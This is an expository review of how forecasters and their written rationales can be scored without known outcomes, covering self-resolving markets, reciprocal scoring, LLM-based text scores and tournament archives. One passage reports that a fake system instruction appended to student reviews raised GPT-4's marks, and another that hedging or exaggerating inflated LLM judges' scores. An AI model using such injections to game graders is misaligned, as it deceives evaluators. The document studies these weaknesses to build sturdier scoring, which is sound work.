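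Questions that separate the models earn the most credit. Among five models, a question that only one gets right is worth 4, one that four get right is worth 1/4, and one that all or none get right is worth nothing. A language model judge accepts or rejects each question, and traders can then bid money for the right to dispute the decision. The winning bidder writes a counter-argument, and the judge reconsiders. A successful challenger gets the money back with a small reward, and an unsuccessful one loses it. This gives people who know of an error a reason to challenge it, but the judge that made the error also decides the challenge.

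The guarantee of full disclosure is only approximate here, because the evidence affects the outcome. A trader who holds shares in model A can gain by hiding questions that A fails. The paper proves that a trader with m questions can change the models' winning probabilities by at most m/(τK) in total by hiding some of them. If a trader has 50 of 1,000 questions and τ is 1, the limit is 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points for each of two models. The organiser can make the gain from hiding evidence as small as they like by raising τ, but cannot eliminate it.

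A high temperature makes the draw a poor guide to quality. With τ at 1, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly beats one that answers 60% only 57% of the time. With τ at 0.1, the better model wins 95% of the time, but the limit on a trader's influence rises to 25 points. Hossain and colleagues reply that the draw only determines payments, and that the organiser can keep the questions and count the scores directly. This is reasonable if the questions are a fair sample. But the theorem only covers traders hiding questions they already have, and anyone with shares in model A can write fifty new questions that favour it.

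### Using the last forecast as the outcome

Test questions can't settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. For questions like this, several schemes use other people's forecasts in place of the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe one that works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier probabilities, and each report once.
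2. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The organiser treats the last report as the chance that the event happened, and pays earlier forecasters the corresponding average of their two possible payments under Hanson's rule.
4. The last few forecasters get a flat fee.

Alice moved the probability from 23% to 50%, for a possible gain of $78 or loss of $43. If the last report is 80%, she receives the average of the two, weighted 80 to 20, which is about $53.

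The last forecaster has seen everyone else's reports, so their probability should be the best informed. If everybody is honest, Alice's best prediction of the last report is her own current probability, because if she expected that report to be higher, she should already have raised hers. But her report also influences the last one. Two forecasts that agree near certainty score better than two that agree near 50%, so she might gain by exaggerating her forecast and moving later ones in the same direction.

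The solution is to have enough other reports in between, each with independent information, to dilute her influence. By the paper's formula, six are enough if each forecaster has a yes-or-no clue that is right 70% of the time. The number rises to 49 if the clues are instead favourable, neutral or unfavourable, with chances of 50%, 30% and 20% if the event will happen and 20%, 30% and 50% if it won't. The formula gives a sufficient number, so fewer might be enough, but 49 informed people is a lot for one question about AI.

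Honest forecasting is an equilibrium if there are enough reports. There are other equilibria, such as everyone repeating the same number. In that case nobody improves on the previous forecast, so the scoring rule pays nothing, except that whoever first moves the market to the agreed number can profit if the opening price was different.

The proof assumes that forecasters share a prior and that their information is independent given the truth, so it doesn't cover the case where everyone has read the same mistaken report. The market also gives forecasters no way to submit a rationale that might expose the mistake. Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step, and describe the results for earlier schemes that pay people based on their peers' answers as limited and mixed.

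*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of the field, describes ordinary markets that settle on their own final prices as bubbles without a fundamental value. It also doesn't count as a success for such markets a 2019 market that correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes of attempts to replicate scientific studies, because participants had traded in the belief that real results would decide their payouts. The researchers paid out at the final prices because the replications took too long. The random ending and single reports of the newer design are meant to give honest forecasters a reason not to follow the market price. They help only if people expect others to be honest, because no outside fact corrects the price.

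### Play money and a chat

Osipov and Osipov (2022), in *From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence*, also settle a market on its own price, but they do so to get people to share reasons. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money and can post in a public chat. The organiser invites them to trade as if the truth of a hypothesis would decide the payout, but a random draw decides it, with the chance of Yes equal to the final price. The market closes only after a period without trading, so that others have time to undo any attempt to distort the price. The organiser can pay participants real money in proportion to their final holdings.

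In the earlier example, a hypothesis and its two rivals each have a probability of 1/3. An expert who has ruled out one rival buys shares in the hypothesis at 33 cents and then posts the proof. Everyone now puts the hypothesis at 50%, and the price rises to 50 cents. If trading ended there, the draw would pay $1 a share half the time, for an expected gain of 17 cents a share. The other expert buys at 50 cents and posts the proof against the remaining rival, and the price rises to $1. When the same experts exchanged only probabilities, they could stay stuck at 50%.

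This reverses the usual incentive for secrecy. In an ordinary market, someone who privately knows that a hypothesis is true can buy shares, tell nobody, and wait for the truth to come out. Here, if the price stays at 33 cents, those shares win only a third of the time, so the trader can expect to profit from the fact only if it persuades other people.

Osipov and Osipov formalised this in 2026. In their model, each person does best to follow the invitation if everybody expects the others to follow it. If, in addition, every piece of private information either settles the hypothesis or rules out some of the ways it could be true or false, the market ends with a proof, a disproof, or all the information in public. The two coins don't meet this condition. Posting one coin would leave the price at 50%, so neither owner has a reason to post, and the market closes without an answer. Osipov and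 Osipov expect such cases to be rare.

The model also assumes that experts can prove what they know and that nobody believes unproved claims. If a false claim does move the price, the paper argues, anyone can profit by trading against it and then refuting it. The person who made up the claim could profit twice, first when it moves the price and again when the refutation moves the price back. A false claim that nobody can refute, such as an invented private conversation, would continue to affect the price, and no outcome would ever expose it.

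Neither paper tests the mechanism. The closest evidence is an earlier experiment on markets in science that Osipov and Osipov describe. Participants bet on the order in which three genes activate each other. When each trader had private information and could learn about the rest only from prices, the market failed to combine the information in half the cases. When the information was public, the final price was right every time. This supports the idea that markets handle public information well, but the experimenters released the information themselves, so the result doesn't show that traders would volunteer it.

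### Reciprocal scoring

Another approach is to ask forecasters directly what other good forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with strong records into two separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The organisers of a 2022 tournament on existential risk used this method, and LEAP's question about the panel's future opinions is related to it.

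Reciprocal scoring might reward honesty because careful research is the best way to predict what careful researchers will conclude, but forecasters can also agree without it. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast pandemic deaths over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and the prize would be the same. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and everyone believes that serious work leads to the same answer, only 500 million remains an equilibrium. Bob and Charlie then have a reason to make the effort, but the answer they all reach could still be wrong.

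Karger and colleagues discuss four ways the method could fail: forecasters might expect the other team to be biased, hold information the other team lacks, be lazy, or collude. They would counter laziness partly with contests for the best rationale within each team, judged on creativity, rigor and accuracy. On private information, they calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it, so a forecaster should take the article into account. If each person's chance is only 1%, the team has a 60% chance of missing it, and the forecaster should probably ignore it.

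They tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. The control group's prizes went to random winners. The table gives the median error in standardised units, where lower is better:

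| Group | Main measure | Secondary measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the control group. On the secondary measure, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring on outcomes (p = 0.03). That measure deserves less weight because it adds up the squared distances between the outcome and five points in each person's forecast range, which penalises people who honestly give a wide range.

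This is good evidence that people try harder when they expect to be compared with experts, but weaker evidence for using the method on questions without outcomes. The superforecasters whose answers served as the target were themselves competing on accuracy, so they still had an incentive to predict real events. On a question about 2100, each group would be predicting the other's answers, and neither would be scored against an outcome. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies or bundles of policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams converged, and Karger and colleagues judge that the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that the government didn't adopt.

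### Predicting a shared error

The main objection to all these schemes is that they may reward people for predicting a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose that in spring 2026 a forecaster had checked FrontierMath's official answers and found far more errors than the 10% mentioned on Metaculus. She puts the chance of a 90% score at 5%, but expects the other group, which hasn't seen her list of errors, to say 23%. Under reciprocal scoring, which scores only numbers, she does best to submit 23% and has a reason to keep quiet about the errors. In Osipov and Osipov's market she could sell shares, post the list to correct the other forecasters, and profit as the price falls.

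In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues accept that teams may agree because they share misconceptions. They suggest choosing forecasters with strong records, who are less likely to share crude biases, though a record on short-run world events may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI in 2070. They also suggest asking for a reciprocal forecast alongside every question that will eventually resolve, and trusting the method only where it helps to predict real events. They expect the link between reciprocal forecasts and real outcomes to weaken as the time horizon grows, but don't know how quickly.

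They also propose scoring explanations in a "hybrid forecasting-persuasion tournament", in which each team submits explanations meant to improve the other team's forecasts. An explanation's score is the average fall in its readers' Brier scores. If a reader moves from 40% to 60% and the event happens, the reader's Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.16, so the explanation scores 0.20. If the event doesn't happen, it scores −0.20. A persuasive explanation therefore scores well only if it makes forecasts more accurate, and organisers can see when the explanations that people find most convincing make their forecasts worse.

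That formula can't be used until the outcome is known. For longer-run questions, Karger and colleagues propose having each team predict how insightful the other team will find an explanation, which gives feedback within days. The objection about shared errors applies here too, since a team that recognises a sound but unpopular argument would score best by predicting a low rating for it. But the raters would at least have read the argument, so the forecaster with the list of FrontierMath errors could change their minds, which she could not do by submitting only a probability of 5%.

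## Tests of scoring rules for written text

Proper scoring rules work for probabilities because a probability can be compared with an outcome, but there is no obvious equivalent for written reasons. An organiser could ask a language model to mark each rationale out of ten, but that would reward people for writing whatever the model tends to mark highly. Several research groups have tried to design text scores that instead reward people for writing what they know.

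### Turning a text into answers

Wu and Hartline (2024) developed ElicitationGPT, which converts written text into a list of answers and scores those answers. They designed it for courses in which students review each other's homework, and they use the instructor's review of the same homework as the ground truth.

1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of several submissions for one assignment and lists the points they raise, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct.
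2. For each submission, the model records whether the instructor was positive or negative on each point. The share of positive answers becomes the prior for that point.
3. The model reads a student's review and records "positive", "negative" or "not mentioned" for each point.
4. A numerical proper scoring rule compares the student's answers with the instructor's, and the scores for the separate points are combined, for example by averaging.

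Wu and Hartline assume "know-it-or-not" reports, meaning that on each point a student either knows the truth or knows nothing beyond the prior. Silence on a point counts as reporting the prior.

Suppose 20% of submissions have a correct base case. The method's main rule then gives these scores:

| Student's review | Score if the base case is correct | Score if it is wrong | Expected score for a student who knows only the prior |
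|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is correct | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Says it is wrong | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the homework expects a score of 0.5 whatever they write, while one who has read it and knows the answer expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7. Correctly reporting the rarer result scores higher because it is harder to guess.

These figures use the rule as restated in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The definition printed in the 2024 paper seems to swap the scores for the two wrong answers. Under that definition, a student who knew nothing would expect to score 0.575 by saying that every base case is wrong.

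If the language model reads every text correctly, students can expect their best score from an honest review. Even if the model makes mistakes, a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't expect a higher score from any review, whatever tricks it contains, than from writing nothing. The model turns any such review into a list of answers unrelated to the particular submission, and under a proper scoring rule no such list scores higher on average than the prior.

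Wu and Hartline tested the method on 628 reviews by 59 students in three university courses. They ranked the students by average score and compared the rankings with the instructors' marks for the same reviews. The most consistent version, which scores only the two topics with the most points, had correlations of 0.63 to 0.65. Marks requested directly from GPT-4 had correlations of 0.84 and 0.73 in two undergraduate courses but 0.43 in a graduate course.

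ElicitationGPT predicted students' overall course grades better than the instructors' own marks did, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.65 compared with 0.47 to 0.55. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the courses had only 12 to 24 students each, the course grade partly depends on peer reviewing, and the researchers tried four versions of the method. Results also depended heavily on the language model. In the two undergraduate courses, the same version had correlations of only 0.18 and 0.11 with the instructors' marks when it ran on the older GPT-3.5.

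The direct marks were easy to manipulate. The researchers added a fake system instruction to the end of each review that told GPT-4 to give a slightly higher mark. Marks rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt warned GPT-4 about such tricks.

### Fitting the rule to human graders

A proper scoring rule can still reward the wrong things. The simplest version of ElicitationGPT gives every point equal weight, while an instructor probably cares more about whether a proof is correct than whether it is tidy. Lu and colleagues therefore fit their Aligned Scoring Rule to the instructor's marks. Each point has six possible scores, one for each combination of the student's three possible answers and the two possible truths. They choose these scores to match the marks as closely as possible, while ensuring that students do best by answering honestly when they know the answer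 and staying silent when they don't. In one fitted example, the score depends heavily on points about correctness and very little on points about clarity.

On individual reviews from the two undergraduate courses, the fitted scores correlated at 0.72 with the instructor's marks, compared with 0.29 for the unfitted average and 0.55 for a language model that marked the reviews directly.

The 0.72 is probably too high. The method produces 10 to 12 points for each assignment, so it has to fit 60 to 72 numbers to only about 23 reviews. The constraints limit how much the numbers can vary, but a flexible rule can still fit so few reviews closely by chance. Lu and colleagues don't describe a test on reviews left out of the fitting.

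### Credit for what two reports share

Many tasks have no instructor's review to treat as the truth. For these, another family of methods uses a second person's report on the same task, and that report doesn't have to be especially good. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) scores a report by how well it helps a language model predict the other person's report.

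A generic report may be easy to predict without seeing another report. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this with a measure called GEM, which subtracts how well the model predicts the second report without seeing the first. Suppose the model gives Bob's review of a paper a probability of 1 in 1,000 at first, and 1 in 50 after reading Alice's review. Alice earns ln 20, or about 3.0. (Real probabilities for whole texts are far smaller, but only the ratio matters.) The average score over many papers estimates the mutual information between the two reviewers' reports, or how much one reveals about the other. In a variant, the model sees the paper's abstract first, so Alice gets no credit for repeating it.

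*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) uses a simpler test, in which a language model judges whether two texts are about the same source. The score is the share of matching pairs the model identifies correctly, minus the share of mismatched pairs it wrongly accepts. If those shares are 90% and 20%, the score is 0.70.

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) applies this idea to single statements. A language model splits Bob's review into statements and checks which of them Alice's review supports. It then checks Alice's review against statements from reviews of unrelated papers. If her review supports six of Bob's ten statements and, on average, one in ten of the unrelated ones, she scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A remark such as "the paper is clearly written" would match statements in both Bob's review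 and the unrelated ones, so it adds little or nothing to her score.

The data-processing inequality implies that rewording or padding a report can't raise its true mutual information with another report. Suppose Alice rewrites her review without looking at the paper again. Anyone who had her first version could have produced the second from it, so the second can't contain more information about Bob's review than the first did. Deleting a substantive point usually lowers the mutual information.

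These methods only estimate mutual information. If the expected score is always within ε of the true mutual information, for both the original text and any rewritten version, then rewriting can raise the expected score by at most 2ε. But a language model's estimates may be least accurate for strange texts, which are what someone trying to cheat would write.

The inequality also doesn't cover a reviewer who goes back to the paper for more material. A reviewer who lists every dataset the paper mentions will probably match other reviews better, even if the list isn't useful. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover padding with real details, and they didn't test it.

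### Deliberate damage and inflation

Xu, Lu and colleagues tested these measures on seven datasets, three of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. They damaged the texts in six ways:

- replacing the text with one from a different task
- deleting every other sentence
- deleting every other sentence and having a language model fill the gaps
- writing a new text from limited material, such as a paper's abstract
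- cutting the text to about a tenth of its length
- reversing its verdict

They also tried to inflate the scores in six ways, by rephrasing the text, adding empty filler, making the tone more positive, making it more negative, hedging every claim, or exaggerating every claim. A measure passed a damage test if scores fell significantly, and it passed an inflation test if they didn't rise significantly. Some changes didn't suit some datasets, which left 37 damage tests and 30 inflation tests.

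For comparison, four language models acted as judges, marking each text directly against a reference text. The correlations in the table are with human ratings, which four of the datasets included:

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings | Damage tests failed (of 37) | Inflation tests failed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
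| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Same-source test on whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Statement-by-statement measure | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

The judges agreed best with human ratings but were the easiest to manipulate. On one dataset of long answers to questions, hedging every claim raised the judges' scores, and so did exaggerating every claim. The figures below are in standard deviations:

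| Change to the answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini | GEM | Statement-by-statement measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | +0.30 | +0.39 | +0.79 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Exaggerated | +0.18 | +0.24 | +0.62 | +0.04 | −0.01 |

The two changes alter the content in opposite directions, so the judges may have been responding to the polish a language model adds when it rewrites a text.

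The choice of model doesn't explain the difference between the methods. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 inflation tests as a judge and none when it did the checking inside the statement-by-statement measure. GPT-5 mini matched human ratings better than GPT-4o mini on all four datasets but still failed 19 tests. Stronger judges than these 2024 and 2025 models might be harder to manipulate.

Judges can also reward people for skipping the work. In the 2024 study, Xu and colleagues replaced human reviews of conference papers with reviews that a language model had written from the abstract alone. A GPT-4o judge raised its scores by 0.72 standard deviations, while the version of GEM that discounts the abstract lowered them by 0.57. The 2026 study had a similar result with medical questions, where answers written from limited material raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores by 1.18. That result is less clear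 because a fluent model's answers might be better than the originals. The statement-by-statement measure didn't score such answers significantly higher, but it didn't score them lower either. All three of its failures were on this kind of substitution.

The same-source test on whole texts passed every inflation test, but this is weak evidence that it is robust. A measure passes whenever the researchers can't detect an increase, so a noisy or insensitive one passes easily. It also failed 15 of the 37 damage tests. The evidence is stronger for the statement-by-statement measure, which detected most damage and usually gave more precise estimates. However, its correlations with human ratings never exceeded 0.47, so paying people by this score would resist the tested tricks but often reward the wrong person.

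All the tricks were also chosen in advance. Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend tests in which an adversary searches for whatever raises the score, which is closer to what forecasters would do if money depended on their scores.

### Why forecast rationales are harder

None of these studies scored forecast rationales. The closest texts they tested were peer reviews, in which a reviewer also argues from evidence to an overall judgment, and some of the measures did worst on them. All seven of GEM's failures on inflation tests were on peer reviews, although the effects were small. For example, rephrasing conference reviews raised scores by 0.07 standard deviations with GEM and 0.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Robertson and Koyejo tested how often their measure scored a pair of faithful texts above a pair in which one text was distorted or careless. It did so 70% to 77% of the time for translations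 and summaries but only 54% of the time for peer reviews, where chance would give 50%.

ElicitationGPT needs a reference text, which a forecast's outcome doesn't provide. If a forecasting question about FrontierMath resolves No, that doesn't show whether the benchmark's error rate was 10%, as the Metaculus page suggested. An organiser could commission an expert review after resolution and use it as the reference. For the FrontierMath question, Epoch AI's later corrections would then count against the 10% claim. But the method also needs a group of similar questions to calculate priors, and the reviewer would decide which reasons counted while already knowing the outcome.

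The assumption that a writer either knows the answer or doesn't also fits forecasting poorly, because forecasters mostly have partial beliefs. If a forecaster thinks a claim with a prior of 20% is 30% likely, her expected score under the rule in the base-case example is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.375, or about 0.56, for stating it as a fact and 0.5 for leaving it out. The rule therefore rewards her for asserting something she thinks is probably false. A Brier score for each claim would fix this if a language model could reliably turn phrases such as "fairly likely" into probabilities. Lu and colleagues note that a text can express such uncertainty, but they left it out because the student reviews in their data almost never expressed any.

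A more basic problem with mutual information is that it rewards overlap. In the *Tell Me Why* model, a rationale is valuable for the evidence that other forecasters don't have. Under a mutual-information score, three forecasters who all summarise the same report would score highly, while someone who alone had found the errors in FrontierMath would get no credit for that discovery. Robertson and Koyejo say that their measure captures information shared with peers, "not correctness". If the forecasters all consulted the same AI model, the score could be high for that reason alone. Xu and colleagues similarly warn in the 2024 paper that if every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, their method might rank GPT-4o first.

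A rationale can also reach a bad conclusion from statements that are all true and relevant. In May 2026, two forecasters could both have written that the best FrontierMath score was about 52% and that a review had flagged fatal errors in a third of the problems. One might have given a 5% chance to a score of 90% by December, and the other a 60% chance. The statements would earn the same credit in both rationales, although at least one forecaster had badly misjudged what they implied. Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs), which score patterns of reasoning in a rationale, are meant to assess how forecasters get from such statements to a conclusion.

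## Tournament archives: do better reasons go with better forecasts?

Forecasting tournaments produce thousands of rationales, each with a probability and, eventually, an outcome. Researchers can use them to check whether people who explain their forecasts well also forecast more accurately. One of the largest archives comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a tournament on world politics that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The organisers encouraged forecasters to write rationales but didn't require them.

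### Early studies that counted words

The first studies relied mostly on software that counts words and phrases. *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017) studied 8,498 ACE rationales that the organisers had shown to other forecasters as tips. Readers rated each tip out of five and could then change their own forecasts. They changed their forecasts more often after highly rated tips (a correlation of 0.45), but the ratings were almost uncorrelated with whether the changes improved the forecasts (0.01).

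Many tips had led to only one change, and a single change can help or hurt by luck, so that second figure would have been low for almost any measure. Schwartz and colleagues therefore set aside 500 tips that had each led to more than three changes. On these, the predictions of a model trained on the wording correlated at 0.21 with improvement, so the text did contain useful information. The length of a tip correlated at only 0.02 with improvement, although it correlated at 0.59 with readers' ratings.

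*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate of 2,284 people who had explained their forecasts on the public site Good Judgment Open. The better forecasters wrote about 50% more, used more numbers, quoted outside sources more often and expressed more uncertainty. A classifier given only the text could tell the two groups apart about 70% of the time.

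In financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings, by contrast, an individual analyst's forecasts tended to be more accurate when the accompanying note expressed less uncertainty. Zong and colleagues suggest that good forecasters hedge more in general, but that any forecaster is more likely to be right when they feel sure.

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues looked for two habits that psychologists associate with good judgment. One is using a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often such things happen (the base rate). For example, forecasters in a 2019 tournament had to predict whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One gave no base rate, writing that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another gave the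 start of one by noting that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. The other habit is weighing considerations that point in opposite directions, which software can partly detect from words such as "however".

In ACE, using comparison classes correlated at 0.32 with a forecaster's accuracy over a year, and weighing opposing views correlated at 0.28. In the 2019 tournament, whose forecasters came from an online labour marketplace, the figures were 0.18 and 0.20. ACE forecasters' own reports of using a comparison class, made by ticking a box, correlated less strongly with accuracy (0.15).

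Some of the ACE correlations probably arose because the organisers trained some forecasters and put some in teams, and both changes affected accuracy as well as writing. The finding on hedging was also inconsistent, since tentative language correlated with accuracy at 0.17 in 2019 but at 0.03 in ACE.

### Sixty patterns and a language model

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to detect flaws that a word count can't measure, such as oversimplifying a problem or ignoring contrary evidence. They wrote short descriptions of sixty reasoning patterns, the EQMs, and predicted whether each would go with better forecasts, worse forecasts or neither. They preregistered their main analysis plan.

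The full archive has 424,764 rationales, but many don't explain the forecast. The phrase "Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times. The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463. Half of these have 35 words or fewer, so the study mostly covers brief notes.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, received the question, its resolution criteria, the date, the probability and the rationale. It scored each pattern 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. Scoring the whole set cost about $400.

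The researchers then combined the scores into one composite using LASSO, a form of regression that gives each pattern a weight and sets the weights of unhelpful patterns to zero. To avoid testing the composite on the same data used to fit it, they fitted the weights on four fifths of the questions, applied them to the remaining fifth, and repeated this until each fifth had been held out once. For scores that describe forecasters, they split the forecasters in the same way.

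They measured accuracy separately for single forecasts and for people. For a single forecast, they subtracted the forecaster's Brier score from that of the local crowd, meaning the median of the previous 11 people's forecasts. A positive result means the forecaster beat the crowd. Suppose the crowd is at 40% and a forecaster says 20%. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster gets 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. If it does, the forecaster gets 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. Comparing people with the crowd on the same question prevents easy questions from making everyone look skilled.

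The person-level measure averages someone's Brier score over every day a question was open, compares it with other people's scores on that question, and then averages the results across a season's questions. Unlike the single-forecast measure, it rewards people for updating their forecasts as news comes in. The analysis included only people with at least ten suitable rationales in a season, which gave 1,770 cases.

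These are the main correlations with accuracy, including two later comparisons with human readers:

| Data and measure | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, EQM composite | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| ACE, older text methods | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| ACE rationales with human ratings, EQM composite | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ACE rationales with human ratings, average rating | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 2025 experiment, EQM composite | 0.16 | 0.46 |
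| 2025 experiment, average human rating | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The comparison was fair to the older methods because the researchers gave them 122 text measures, including the detector for comparison classes, and fitted them the same way.

A correlation of 0.19 accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy between forecasts, and one of 0.51 accounts for about 26% of the variation between forecasters. The difference is mostly due to luck, which affects single forecasts but largely averages out over many questions. The EQM score for a single forecast is therefore a better guide than 4% suggests, but an organiser who paid for each rationale according to its score would still often pay the wrong person.

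### Patterns that helped and hurt

The table lists the weights of some of the most influential patterns and of one that had surprisingly little influence. The two columns use different accuracy scales, so weights can be compared only within a column.

| Pattern | What GPT-4o looks for | Weight, single forecasts | Weight, forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | The probability fits the written reasons | +0.023 | +0.046 |
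| Timing | The forecaster takes account of the time left | +0.001 | +0.032 |
| Teaming Agree | The forecaster agrees with a teammate's point | +0.003 | +0.025 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | The forecaster calls an outcome inevitable or impossible | +0.011 | +0.014 |
| Statistical Reasoning | The forecaster uses past data or base rates | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Extreme Confidence | The forecaster writes that something will or won't happen | −0.019 | 0 |
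| Confirmation Bias | The forecaster cites only evidence for a favoured outcome | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Simplification Bias | The forecaster oversimplifies a complex situation | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| Forecast and Rationale Misalign | The probability doesn't fit the written reasons | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Inside View | The forecaster ignores past cases | 0 | −0.027 |

When each pattern was tested separately, 23 had clearly significant correlations with accuracy at the level of single forecasts, and 21 of those were in the direction the researchers had predicted. At the level of forecasters, 34 of the 36 clearly significant correlations were in the predicted direction. Relying on gut feeling and writing in vague generalities went with worse forecasts, while verifiable facts and concrete detail went with better ones.

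The weights are harder to turn into advice. Each one measures what a pattern adds once the others are known, so base rates may still be useful despite the tiny weight on Statistical Reasoning. Someone who uses them will also tend to avoid the Inside View pattern, which has a large negative weight. The weights on confident language are more puzzling, because Extreme Confidence counts against a forecast and Inevitable or Impossible counts in its favour, although their descriptions are nearly the same. Speculative words such as "could" and "might" have negative weights in both columns, which doesn't fit the finding from Good Judgment Open that better forecasters express more uncertainty.

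Forecast and Rationale Align, the pattern with the largest weight in both columns, depends on the probability as well as the text. If the two imagined forecasters who knew the same facts about FrontierMath and gave 5% and 60% had both written that a score of 90% was very unlikely, the one who gave 60% would fail on this pattern. This check is useful, and it can't be made using only the rationale. But because the composite includes it, the composite's success isn't entirely evidence about the quality of the written reasons.

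The scores also depend on how the researchers asked for them. GPT-4o normally scored all sixty patterns at once. When the researchers had it score each pattern separately on a sample of 500 rationales, only 60% of the scores stayed the same, and it found clear evidence of the pattern "Forecast and Rationale Misalign" in 497 of the 500. Including the opposite pattern in the same list apparently keeps the model from finding faults in nearly every rationale. The choice of model mattered less. Scores from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave correlations of 0.15 for forecasts and 0.54 for forecasters.

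### Better at finding the worst than the best

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. Forecasters did worse than the local crowd by 0.13 on average in the lowest group, but by only 0.04 in the third-lowest. Accuracy barely improved above that. The lowest and highest groups differed by 0.01 within the middle third and by 0.02 within the top third. Scores for forecasters, rather than for individual forecasts, remained informative further up the range, but they too distinguished the weakest forecasters most clearly.

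The arithmetic of Brier scores probably explains part of this. If the crowd says 20% and the event doesn't happen, the crowd's score is 0.04, so nobody can beat it by more than 0.04. Someone who said 90% scores 0.77 worse than the crowd. Big gains are possible only when the crowd is badly wrong, so there is more bad forecasting than brilliant forecasting to detect with any marker.

Bad reasoning is also easier to identify from the text of a rationale than good reasoning is. A model can detect unsupported certainty, or a number that contradicts the text, without subject knowledge. Choosing between two sensible rationales requires checking whether the cited facts are right and judging how much they matter, and the patterns don't test that. Many forecasters also leave out much of what they know, especially in a 35-word rationale.

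This asymmetry matters when combining forecasts. The researchers ranked the first thirty forecasts on each question by various measures, kept the top ten or twenty, and compared their mean or median with that of all thirty. Ranking by the single-forecast EQM score barely improved the median, even though that score was the best available predictor of a single forecast's accuracy.

The median already limits the effect of most of the poor forecasts that the score removes. Suppose five people say 10%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 90%, and the score correctly identifies the 90% as a poor forecast. Removing it lowers the mean from 29% to 14% but the median only from 15% to 13.5%. To improve a median much further, a score has to distinguish good forecasts from average ones.

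Ranking people by their average EQM profile worked better. Combining this ranking with past accuracy produced the clearest gains, probably because a season's rationales show who is consistently careful. The gain might be smaller in practice, because the profiles covered the entire season, including rationales written after the thirty forecasts in question, which an organiser working in real time wouldn't have yet. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues present EQMs as a method that needs only one rationale and no track record. That is true of the single-forecast score, but the average profile that helped aggregates needs several rationales from each person, though not the outcomes of their forecasts.

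Other researchers have had more success with text. On Good Judgment Open, *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) found that models given the question and the rationales predicted outcomes significantly better than a weighted vote during the first three quarters of a question's life. The models used no information about who wrote each rationale, but they could learn from its content, such as a reported event. EQMs deliberately measure only general habits of reasoning, which may explain why they were less successful. This explanation fits the theoretical argument that rationales are valuable for the evidence they contain.

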